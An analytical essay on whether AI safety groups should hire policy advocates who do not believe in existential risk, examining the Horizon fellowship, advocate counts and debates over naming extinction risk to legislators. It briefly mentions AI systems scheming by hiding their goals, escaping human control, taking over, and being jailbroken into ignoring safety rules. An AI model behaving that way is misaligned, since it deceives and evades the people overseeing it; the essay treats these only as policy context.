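# Recruiting AI policy advocates who do not believe in existential risk

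## Who AI safety groups recruit for policy work, and why belief matters to them

AI safety groups are organisations whose founders or main funders are motivated mainly by concern about catastrophic or existential risk from artificial intelligence. Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A few dozen such groups now work on public policy. They write reports, draft bills, train people for government jobs and lobby legislators.

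Most of the people AI safety groups meet in politics do not share their concern about existential risk, or do not put it first. Many still want AI governed because they worry about jobs, children, a handful of companies gathering too much power, or a government that lacks the expertise to oversee AI. Here, "milder concerns" means reasons that do not depend on existential risk, though some, such as losing a livelihood, are serious.

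Suppose one of these people is a congressional aide. She knows how a bill picks up cosponsors and whose objection can kill an amendment. She thinks AI is powerful and that Congress does not understand it. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, saw evidence of that lack of understanding. In early 2025 he met a House member who did not know that humans cannot simply read off how a language model works, and a district office director who asked for material explaining what a data centre is. But the aide does not expect AI to kill everyone. Should an AI safety group train her, hire her, or ally with people who think like her?

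A group that turns the aide away because she does not already take existential risk seriously is applying a belief requirement, which may be stated or tacit. Tacit requirements are probably more common. Some hiring managers in the field describe screening questions about the events candidates have attended and the vocabulary they use. The aide could fail those questions even if no one asks her about extinction.

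Belief also comes in degrees. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (July 2026), by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, describes four levels for policymakers. At Level 0, a person knows that serious people see a big problem. At Level 1 she is convinced of existential risk, at Level 2 she pushes for measures against it, and at Level 3 she does so even at some personal sacrifice. The aide is at Level 0, and the same author roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers met in international forums have not reached even that level. A group could reasonably require Level 2 of its chief lobbyist without requiring any level of a trainee.

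### Recruiting, framing and coalition

The debate runs together three acts that carry different risks.

AI safety groups recruit people by giving them jobs, fellowships or training places. The recruits then use their own judgement for years, often where nobody from the group can see them. The best-known case is the Horizon fellowship, which places staff in the US government without testing their beliefs.

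Framing an issue means choosing the concern through which to present it, such as extinction, jobs or child safety, and speakers can do this without changing their own beliefs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that campaigners addressing the public should "meet them where they are", while granting that ControlAI, a campaign group, won over more than a hundred parliamentarians by talking about catastrophic risk. That argument is about framing and has no bearing on whom to hire. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) that existential risk is his primary concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He would meet any requirement to believe in existential risk, even though he wants to talk about children and data centres.

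In a coalition, separate groups work for the same demand for their own reasons. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had all endorsed a shared declaration whose priorities included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. This coalition did not require hiring anyone. Partners can also separate after a vote, whereas an employee with other priorities remains on staff.

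Arguments about one activity often cite evidence about another. *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, for example, reports a test of messages on 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. That result is a reason to think carefully about public messaging, but it isn't evidence about whether the aide would make a good lobbyist.

### How a message drifts

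AI safety groups fear that all three acts could lead to message drift, in which what a group says or asks for gradually moves away from its founding concern. This can happen in at least three ways, which call for different precautions.

New members can bring other priorities. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) records some of what surprised a contractor who spent part of the spring of 2026 mapping the field for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. One surprise was the Human Line Project, which collects accounts of people who suffered psychosis in connection with chatbots. The contractor took "AI safety" to mean first of all preventing extinction or disempowerment, and was a little embarrassed to think that a group built around mental health was far from the most effective use of effort. If ten people with one of these outlooks joined an organisation of twenty with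 the other, its budget would change even if everyone acted in good faith.

A group's existing members can soften its message without any newcomers. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, and its head now considers that a mistake. According to the same essay, almost all the think tanks whose members discuss existential risk freely with its author obscure the subject in public. This is one person's experience, and that person campaigns for more candour, so the claim calls for some caution. But if it is even half right, hiring only believers protects a group's message much less than defenders of that rule suppose, because believers can also play down the risk.

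Capture occurs when newcomers or allies with other aims come to set a movement's direction. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that building a popular movement on everyday concerns could lead to this. Careful hiring does little to prevent it. The terms of the alliance matter more, above all whether a group can leave when the shared demand changes.

Whether drift is a loss depends on who is right about the risk. If extinction is as unlikely as the aide thinks, a group that shifts its focus towards jobs and child safety has corrected a mistake, though its founders and funders will disagree.

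### How many people do this work

AI safety groups are under pressure to recruit widely partly because AI governance has far fewer advocates, who try to persuade officials or the public, than researchers, who develop policy ideas. In 2025 Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates working on AI governance in the United States (two half-time employees count as one full-time equivalent), or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

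He worked from organisations' public websites and LinkedIn. He counted anyone with a title such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and anyone in government relations or communications as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisations did. He left out government employees, most professors, technical alignment researchers and groups focused on recruiting or fundraising.

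The count has weaknesses, some of which he named himself. He made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance, and he did not publish his list, so others can repeat the count but cannot check his entries. He was also arguing that the field should move people from research into advocacy, and the ratio supports that argument. He left out the ten people at his own organisation, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a forecasting institute, and counting them all as researchers would raise it to about 4.0. So "between three and four" looks fair on his definitions.

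Green-Lowe's count of 55.75 advocates includes people with a broad range of opinions, provided they seemed to favour some active governance of AI. It therefore doesn't show how many advocates believe in existential risk, and nobody has published that figure.

Newer figures measure other things. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the worldwide field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The non-technical total covers research institutes and public bodies as well as campaigners. The contractor's survey for MATS is more recent, but its results were still unpublished when the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* appeared. The notes explain that such counts are imprecise because one person can hold posts at four organisations, the counts omit contractors, and some groups give AI only a fifth of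 their effort. They also put Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that a former congressman founded, at 34 employees. Not all of them lobby, but the figure equals three-fifths of Green-Lowe's national total for advocates, so a single group's hiring can change that total substantially. No newer ratio seems to have replaced his, and the head of CeSIA was still using 3.6 in July 2026.

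By any of these counts, safety groups have few advocates compared with the other side. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) uses House lobbying records to count 6,110 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, compared with 1,672 at the end of 2022. The comparison is crude because the 2025 total may include the same lobbyist once for each client, many lobbyists spend only part of their time on AI, and some were fighting over data centres and electricity. Still, the US Chamber of Commerce alone had 91 lobbyists working on AI.

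### The case for openness, and the case against

A group that hires only people who believe in existential risk has few candidates to choose from, and few of them are political operators. Research attracts people who like to sit alone and read, while lobbying needs people who enjoy meeting strangers and can tell what they want. Hiring managers filling senior operations jobs report that they find juniors who share the mission and seniors who do not, and there is little reason to expect policy jobs to be easier to fill. Hiring people who do not share the belief may also make a group more credible. Much of the early money and talent in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning, and Transformer cites a former Biden official's remark to Politico that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists "are the devil". An aide with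 no tie to the movement does not bring that reputation to a meeting. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, so the constituencies that organise will shape the result.

The case against recruiting her is that she may accept a compromise that gives up what the group most wanted. Suppose a bill requires audits of AI companies and also limits how large a model they may train. The industry offers to accept the audits if the limit is dropped. The aide takes the deal and counts it a victory, which it is by her own standards. Her colleague who fears extinction may think she has given up the bill's most important clause. The aide has not been dishonest, and more political skill would not have prevented this outcome; it might even have closed the deal sooner. The head of CeSIA makes a related point about officials, saying that a recommendation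 adopted without its rationale is "quite brittle" because once it becomes inconvenient, nobody understands it well enough to defend it. If such compromises continue for several years, the group may become large and respected while its work no longer serves its original purpose.

A trainee's own convictions matter more when an AI safety group helps her into a Senate office than when it employs her. Professional lobbyists routinely represent clients they disagree with, but those clients can instruct and dismiss them. An AI safety group has the same control over its employees. A trainee in a Senate office owes her work to the senator, and the group should not instruct her.

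### Which policies need the belief

How often the aide's priorities differ from the group's depends on what the group is asking for. The table shows how far her concerns would lead her to support each of five common proposals.

| Policy | Reasons from milder concerns | What existential risk adds | Could the aide support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Outsiders check claims about child safety, discrimination and security | Outsiders test whether a model would escape human control | Yes, though she may want different tests |
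| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report fraud and hidden harms | Employees may be the only people to see a dangerous model before release | Yes |
| Transparency | Officials and customers learn what companies have built | Governments get early warning of dangerous abilities | Yes, though she may want different disclosures |
| Limits on training | Government gains time to catch up; power concentrates more slowly | A model may be dangerous before anyone sells it | Perhaps, if the limit costs little |
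| A pause | Workers gain time to adjust | Building a more capable system is itself the danger | Hardly, at the likely cost |

Concerns about AI divide roughly into how it is used and how it is made. People worried about jobs or children can usually get what they want from rules on how companies sell and deploy AI, which are far less disruptive than stopping development. Those worried about losing control of AI have to care about what happens inside the company before a system is deployed.

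The CeSIA essay reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world keeps making as little effort to prevent it as it does now, and at about 19% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. These are one researcher's guesses, and he had earlier put the lower figure at 7%. But someone who believes estimates close to these will accept large sacrifices for a slowdown, while someone who puts the risk near zero would see almost no benefit in making them.

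Belief in existential risk does not by itself determine which policies someone supports. Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, takes superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) fairly seriously but still prefers light regulation, because he distrusts the government that would regulate it and fears locking in bad rules. He might meet a safety group's belief requirement and still oppose many of the policies it wants. Conversely, residents who don't want a data centre near their town, whatever they think about extinction, may demand a moratorium on building them, which would also restrict AI training.

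The shared policies are also less safe than they look, because bills described the same way can require different things. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would require companies to submit their most advanced systems for evaluation before release and penalize those that don't. The evaluations would test for loss of control and for scheming, in which a system hides its goals. The aide could sincerely support mandatory evaluation and still replace those tests with child safety tests if the bill lacked votes. The result would still be an evaluation bill, so she would have little reason to advise her senator against it.

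## The Horizon fellowship: placing staff in government without a test of belief

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, and pays them while they work in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. Much of its early money came from a foundation close to effective altruism, but Horizon says it does not screen fellows for their views. It can therefore place people like the aide in offices where AI safety groups cannot instruct them.

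Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, got the idea while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He had helped launch CSET after a doctorate in political science and a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. In 2019 he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. They were risky hires, he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He knew of very few programmes that could help the technical people start working in policy.

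Nothing in that account depends on a risk of extinction. Zwetsloot thought AI might change society a great deal and wanted the change to be good. Horizon's link with existential risk is its funders, and if it counts as an AI safety group, it does so because of them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the work on AI risk, incubated the fellowship because Zwetsloot had neither a legal entity nor experience of running a nonprofit. It provided almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

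Later money is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists two large grants for 2024: $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage accounts for individual donors, so the filings name the account manager rather than the person who decided to give. The larger grant's stated purpose is "health". Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum, and the list does include small givers such as the Maurice Amado Foundation, which gave $25,000 over two years. But most of the money could still have come from one group of donors, and the filings do not show whether it did.

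### From application to placement

Horizon is now choosing fellows to start in 2027. Its call for applicants, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), offers three levels.

| Level | Typical experience | Length | Base salary | Where they can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks |
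| Fellow | 3 or more years, or a PhD | 12 months, with a possible second term | $130,000 | Executive branch, Congress or think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 or more years, including leadership | 12 months, with a possible second term | $190,000 or more | Executive branch, Congress or think tanks |

Everyone also gets $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development.

Horizon wants people who will "put their expertise to work on the hardest problems in emerging technology policy", and says it values "attitude, abilities, and knowledge more than formal credentials". Strong candidates know their technology from a job, a degree, research or serious private study, and they need no policy experience. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. Horizon does not list concern about extinction or any other particular danger among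 its criteria.

Zwetsloot has said he also looks for humility and a willingness to accept a public-sector salary for the long run. In 2023 most fellows earned a base of $105,000, which has since risen by about 24%. He explained that he tried to set the figure high enough that money was no reason to refuse and low enough not to attract people who would never take a government job afterwards. Applicants must give something up to accept this salary, so it tests their motivation for public service.

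Horizon could still tacitly select for belief through interviews or references, as some other organisations in the field do, but the evidence that it does so is weak. A source close to the institute told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism, and some have published essays attacking its apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Training runs part-time and online from January to March and ends with a weekend in Washington. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. Matching follows in April and May. Each fellow decides which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. The offices make the offers. Horizon says nearly every fellow finds a place and most have several offers.

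Matching is a second round of selection, and Horizon does not control it. A member of Congress who distrusts AI regulation can pick a fellow who agrees with him, and the fellow can seek him out for the same reason. Once the placement starts, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs all the fellow's work.

A fellow's own beliefs matter more when the host office gives her more freedom to choose her work. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) describes a fellow from TechCongress, a similar programme, who had little such freedom. She hoped in 2019 to work on consumer protection but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, where her work included a bill to extend broadband. She also learned that rank and committee seats counted for more than good ideas. Offices can allow much more freedom on AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank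 that runs its own fellowship for conservative staff, told Transformer for *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that he hears from aides whose boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. A fellow in such an office could choose between a child safety bill and one about loss of control, so her priorities would matter a great deal.

Horizon has recently added programmes for people at other points in their careers. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes nine months of online mentoring and job-hunting help for people trying to enter the field. An AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which the listings site Opportunity Desk advertised this summer, sends experienced people to executive branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security. This second programme selects by subject, so a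 fellow who spends a year on the security of advanced models is doing work that AI safety groups care about, whatever she thinks the odds of extinction are. For a funder who wants some assurance about relevance, choosing the subject may work better than asking about beliefs, and it is much easier to defend in public.

### Placements and careers

Horizon says it has more than 100 fellows and alumni, up from more than 85 a year earlier. It had placed just over 50 when Founders Pledge recommended it to donors in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. For comparison, the technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office, which took over part of advising Congress on science, also has a little over 100 staff. Horizon's network is larger than Green-Lowe's national count of advocates, though fellows are not advocates.

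Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government. TechCongress, now in its eleventh year with 140 people placed, reports that two-thirds of its graduates moved into public service and nonprofit organisations. Horizon's rate is higher, but the two programmes define success differently, and "policy" is broad enough to include a lobbying job at an AI company. Horizon also selects people who say they want a career in government, so its high rate partly reflects whom it admitted. Both figures are self-reported. In the previous year's call for applications, carried on the jobs site PCDN, the same 90% applied to "dozens of alumni", so a handful of people leaving would have changed it noticeably.

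The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others went to the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House, the Heritage Foundation and the RAND Corporation. A programme with a belief requirement probably wouldn't place fellows so evenly across both parties, though no one has tried one on this scale. The even split could equally be because both parties are short of technical staff.

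The fellows' work is more mixed than the funding would suggest. By late 2023 their projects included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia, and one fellow had helped to run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Several of these projects are at best loosely related to existential risk, so a funder who cares only about AI catastrophe is paying for them in order to get the more relevant work.

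Founders Pledge called Horizon one of the best bets for supporting talent of this kind, citing the positions its fellows had secured, its choice of technologies and its bipartisan advisory board. These are reasons to think that Horizon gets capable people into government and keeps them there, but the placement figures don't show whether this reduces the risk from AI.

### The charge that fellows spread fear of extinction

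In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) covered the findings in Fortune. Senator Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI, and his three chief lieutenants, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of the fellows working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would constrain companies now.

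The story came at a bad time for groups with the same funders. Three days after Lazzaro's column, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had sprung up in the city, most of them with links to effective altruism, and that some wanted limits on the development of advanced models. Horizon said that, unlike those groups, it had no policies to promote, but someone who read about all of them in one week could understandably have missed the difference.

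The Examiner wrote about Horizon again after August 2025, this time focusing on export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Horizon had published profiles of two fellows who worked on these controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both then received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. The Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer.

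That is suggestive at most. Many supporters of export controls, especially national security hawks, don't think about extinction, and a Republican senator who is tough on China doesn't need a fellow's prompting to support them. The reporting shows that certain donors funded the salaries of people who worked in offices handling issues those donors cared about. It does not identify a case in which a fellow changed a policy, let alone did so out of fear that AI would kill everyone.

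Some critics object to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believe. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, says it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute broadly supports private fellowships but asks, in Transformer's article, why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Lazzaro and the Examiner both say the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the fellows' salaries.

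Horizon has said for years that it neither takes nor teaches policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts set the agenda. It told the Examiner that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it does not screen for ideological alignment. In 2023 Zwetsloot described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as hands-off from the start and cited a written policy of refusing money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Asked about fellows from big AI companies, he said that some former employees were quite critical of their old employers.

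These replies answer the accusation of indoctrination better than they answer Stretton's accusation. A donor can back the programme because he expects its graduates to lean his way on average, without ever mentioning a policy to anyone. A fellow who hopes for a career in a field with few funders may notice what those funders like without being told by Horizon. Still, a belief requirement would make the charge much worse, because critics who can now only suspect donors' motives could then point to staff who had been selected for their beliefs.

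Choosing fellows for their fear of AI has become riskier. Trump administration officials spent part of September 2026 attacking effective altruism by name (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the ideology "dangerous". Horizon says some of its alumni now work in that department. If Horizon had chosen them for their fear of AI, officials would have an easy reason to turn away future fellows.

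### The charge that fellows do not care

Mikhail Samin made nearly the opposite complaint on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write. His short post *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* claimed that Horizon's people are not convinced of existential risk, which he thought many in the field had yet to realise. He later added that some readers had told him of different experiences with a minority of Horizon people.

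One commenter thought that Horizon deliberately mixed people worried about existential risk with people who broadly want technology policy to go well, and that both aims were laudable. Another was more alarmed because, as far as they could tell, some fellows were "pulling the rope backwards, not sideways", meaning that they were working against efforts to reduce the risk, which is worse than working on something else. This commenter wrote that, for a lot of people, good technology policy means rules that do not slow down technology companies. If this commenter is right, it is unclear whether Horizon does more good than harm.

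The evidence for all this is weaker than the press's. When someone asked Samin what his belief was based on, he cited conversations with many people, some at Horizon and some who talk to people there. One commenter said that the only fellow they had spoken to, a couple of years before, did not care about existential risk. Another shared Samin's impression but called the evidence for it weak. This commenter also found Horizon opaque and had written to the institute a couple of weeks earlier without getting a reply. Nobody named a fellow who had worked against safety or described what such a fellow had done.

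Horizon has in effect conceded the central point. It told a newspaper that it does not screen for ideology and that its fellows span the spectrum, so it is not claiming that they fear extinction. Samin was describing the fellowship's design, and the people he said were surprised had assumed from its funding that it must screen for ideology.

Neither charge refutes the other, because they concern different people. The newspapers looked mainly at who paid, and Samin at what the fellows thought. Donors who fear extinction can pay for fellows who do not, and a cohort with a few believers and a few sceptics would give each critic examples. The two sides directly disagree only about whether fellows, taken together, push policy towards reducing existential risk, and neither has more than a few cases as evidence.

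### What to ask instead

One commenter in the LessWrong thread thought the field pays too much attention to whether people believe in existential risk, and that plenty of candidates could say they care about it without making it a priority or having a considered view of how to reduce it. The commenter proposed imagining a staffer called Alice in three situations. In the first, a senator asks her what he needs to know about AI. In the second, a colleague asks her about a well-known text, such as *AI 2027* (a scenario of rapid AI progress), or a talk by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and she has to discuss it in some depth for at least fifteen minutes. In the third, a senator gives her a free hand in technology policy and asks what she would like to work on.

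The first two questions mostly show whether Alice knows the subject and can explain it. The congressional aide would do well on the first because she knows what senators need, and she could pass the second after a few weeks of reading, without changing her mind about anything. The question about what a candidate would do with a free hand shows more about priorities. If the aide says she would build up the government's technical staff, and a rival candidate says he would work on tests for loss of control, the funder has learned something that a direct question about belief might have missed. But a funder who then hires only the rival is requiring belief again, with a better way of testing for it.

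That seems to be what the commenter wanted. They recommended asking candidates for their biggest priorities among all the concerns about AI. They thought asking whether existential risk is important was a bad question, especially on its own, because anyone can say yes. They also complained about references, saying that people would call Alice amazing and then admit, when pressed, that they knew little about her work and were repeating what others had said.

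Another participant objected that people who merely professed concern had let the field down many times. Funders, the participant said, gave them a great deal of money without asking whether they believed that AI may kill everyone and held this as their first priority or close to it. The participant named no grants, though many readers of the forum could probably think of some. The objection is a good reason for funders to examine candidates' priorities closely, but a weak argument for a simple test of belief, because by this account the people who let the field down had said the right things and would have passed. The commenter replied that funders would be let down less often if they asked more searching questions, and was not sure that the two of them disagreed.

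None of these questions tests whether Alice would be good at politics. In *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Schneider concluded from a conversation with Zwetsloot and Kumar Garg, who advises science donors, that policymaking rewards immersion and coalition-building more than technical or academic brilliance. Someone could talk about Bengio for an hour and be bad at finding a cosponsor. Horizon's paid work test and reference checks may show political skill better than conversation does, and a first placement shows it better still.

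### When an open cohort is worth more than a screened one

To illustrate the dispute with invented numbers, suppose that each fellow who advances the goal of reducing existential risk is worth 1 unit. If a programme with a belief requirement finds 10 fellows and all of them advance that goal, its cohort is worth 10 units.

A programme without the requirement finds 40. Of these, 30% (12 people) advance the goal, 60% (24 people) make no difference to it, and 10% (4 people) work against it, each doing harm *h*. If *h* is 1, one opponent cancels one supporter. The open cohort is worth

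12 − 4*h*,

which exceeds 10 only if *h* is below 0.5. An opponent must therefore do less than half as much harm as a supporter does good. That is a demanding condition, and on these numbers someone who thinks the two are about equally effective should prefer to screen.

Suppose that each neutral fellow adds 0.1, because a competent person helps an office oversee AI a little better whatever she thinks about extinction. The 24 of them add 2.4, which brings the total to 14.4 − 4*h*, and the open cohort does better as long as *h* is below 1.1. This small benefit is enough to reverse the result in the case where opponents are as effective as supporters. There is some reason to expect such a benefit. Transformer's article argues that offices without technical knowledge rely on briefings from AI companies instead. A fellow who can tell when a company's account is slanted is useful to anyone who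 wants AI governed.

Other changes to the assumptions matter as much:

| Assumption | Open cohort | Screened cohort | Open cohort wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12 − 4*h* | 10 | *h* is below 0.5 |
| Each neutral fellow adds 0.1 | 14.4 − 4*h* | 10 | *h* is below 1.1 |
| Two of the ten screened fellows only professed concern and add nothing | 12 − 4*h* | 8 | *h* is below 1 |
| Supporters are 25% of the open cohort and neutral fellows 65% | 10 − 4*h* | 10 | Never; they tie at *h* = 0 |
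| Both programmes have 10 places | 3 − *h* | 10 | Never |

The third case puts numbers on the reply about burnt funders. A screen that lets through a couple of pretenders loses much of its advantage. The fourth shows that the starting case is fragile, since a drop of five percentage points in the share of supporters removes the argument for openness unless neutral fellows contribute something.

An open programme is better only if screening for belief would make the cohort smaller, which happens when suitable believers are scarce. If money is the limit instead, an open programme gives neutral fellows places that believers could have taken. At Horizon's current rates, a standard fellow costs about $150,000 a year in salary, benefits and professional development, so 40 fellows cost about $6 million a year and 10 cost about $1.5 million, before training and staff. The comparison of 40 fellows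 with 10 assumes that the funder has no better use for the other $4.5 million.

An average can also mislead because one person may account for all of it. Three of the four opponents might achieve nothing while the fourth, on the right committee at the right moment, helps to remove a provision worth 5 units. The average harm is then 1.25 units, above both main thresholds. A single well-placed supporter could just as easily shift the total in the other direction.

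Horizon's published figures include only one of the quantities in this calculation, the size of an open cohort. Nobody appears to have measured how many fellows advance the goal, ignore it or work against it, how much harm an opponent does, what a neutral fellow's competence is worth, or how many applicants would pass a screen. Samin's correction implies that a minority of Horizon's people care about existential risk, but that could mean 30% or 5%.

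The share of fellows holding each view would be the easiest to find out. An anonymous survey of 20 fellows, drawn at random from about 100, would estimate the proportion worried about existential risk to within roughly 20 percentage points, if they all answered honestly. That could distinguish a cohort with 20% believers from one with 70%, though it could not reliably measure a small group of opponents. Horizon has an obvious reason not to commission the survey, because the result would support either the newspapers' story, if the figure was high, or Samin's, if it was low.

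## Naming extinction risk to legislators: the Center for AI Policy and ControlAI

Horizon does not ask its fellows about extinction, but two advocacy groups made it central to what they told legislators. The Center for AI Policy, which worked in Washington until 2025, and ControlAI, which began approaching British parliamentarians at the end of 2024, both told politicians they had come because advanced AI might kill everyone. Their experience is relevant to whether a group should hire the aide, because a politician who hears that claim may well ask her whether she believes it.

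### The argument for giving the real reason

Mikhail Samin, the critic of Horizon, argued for candour in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (2023). Advocates commonly plan to ask for AI rules on grounds that politicians already accept, slow the industry a little, and bring up extinction once politicians trust them. Samin thought this could be worse than doing nothing.

Samin argues that governments usually manage the effects of a technology and hardly ever stop anyone developing it. So if an advocate warns that AI may help terrorists make bioweapons, or that users can "jailbreak" a chatbot (trick it into ignoring its safety rules), politicians will pass a law about bioweapons or jailbreaks, and the companies will fix only the problem named in the law. In his example, OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology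 from training data. The law achieves what its backers wanted, but both companies can still legally train larger systems, and they do so until one of these systems pursues goals of its own and kills everyone.

The advocate could go back and ask for an amendment, but Samin listed four things that would have to go right. The politicians would still have to be taking her calls after the bill had moved on. They would have to accept that there is a second danger, quite unlike the first, and still want to help her after learning that she had been worried about it all along. They would also have to win over everyone else with a stake in the existing law, including colleagues who backed it because they expected the economic benefits of AI to follow once jailbreaks were fixed. If each step independently had a 50% chance, she would succeed about one time in sixteen.

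Samin also thought the plan was dishonest and likely to be exposed. He imagined a newspaper story about Luddites who infiltrate political elites because they fear the Terminator, and wrote that a plan is bad if it would fail once your new friends read that story. Politico's October 2023 coverage of AI fellows was similar.

Samin had two smaller worries about advocates who borrow other people's concerns. He thought intelligence officials hear talk of a dangerous capability ten times louder than talk of the danger, so a warning can make a government want the technology. Advocates can also get an unfamiliar subject wrong. One group claimed on its website that bad actors would more likely than not use AI to hack everything and bring down society. Samin is not a cybersecurity expert, but he expected any such expert to dismiss the story. He spoke to the group, and it made some changes.

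The two main objections apply differently to the aide. She is not hiding anything when she says that Congress lacks expertise, because that is her real reason for wanting AI governed. Samin allowed that honest arguments omitting extinction might be fine if made very carefully. But lock-in is a worse problem in her case, because after winning a law about jailbreaks she would see no need to amend it, whereas a believer would intend to.

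### The replies, and Samin's second thoughts

One commenter answered that advocates can both push for modest rules, such as testing models before release, and mention extinction as far as is politically useful. Meanwhile, they gain experience and contacts that will help them win stronger laws later.

Another argued that even flawed rules would establish AI as an unsafe industry in need of oversight, and illustrated this with some invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI develops slowly enough for people to see warnings and react. If modest rules succeed half the time in that case, and never when AI develops fast, they succeed 40% of the time overall. A more drastic plan that works 5% of the time in either case is much worse. Samin replied that we live in one particular world, and that if survival is hard in it, we had better face that. This does not really answer the argument,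 which is about what to do when we don't know which world we are in. Disputing the 50% figure would have been a stronger reply, though modest rules would still beat the drastic plan if they worked in more than about 6% of the slow cases.

A member of the Center for AI Policy's staff later pointed out that Congress has repealed, on average, less than one law outright per two-year term. That supports Samin's fear of lock-in, but a badly drafted law against extinction risk would be just as hard to remove. The staff member suggested writing expiry dates into laws, which would help in either case.

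Samin has since moved some way towards his critics. After talking to people who work in policy, he wrote that it might be fine to use other risks to get a meeting and then talk about existential risk too. He had also learned that meetings go better when there is a draft bill to discuss, and that newcomers should bring someone with long experience. He added that politicians who agree to meet after a cold email may be polite but not very interested, and that a better sign is how much effort they put into helping you. A later note on the post says that his views have changed further and that the text no longer fully represents them.

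### What the Center for AI Policy did

In its launch announcement, the Center for AI Policy promised to be "explicit about extinction risk with policy makers". Its leaders thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and they wanted the United States to have what they called a stop button. Their bill would have created a federal authority to license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware that runs them, and shut down development in a clear emergency. It would also have made developers strictly liable for extreme harms, so they would have to pay for the damage even if nobody could prove they were careless.

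The group knew that this was ambitious, so each year it also published a list of smaller requests. In 2025 these were whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and safety planning by the leading developers. It also held eight briefings for congressional staff, on subjects that included education, cybersecurity and jobs, and published accompanying reports on subjects as distant from extinction as music. Over 150 staffers attended the briefings. This is close to the approach that Samin came to favor. The group used milder concerns to attract staffers, but it was not deceiving anyone, because it had published its motive.

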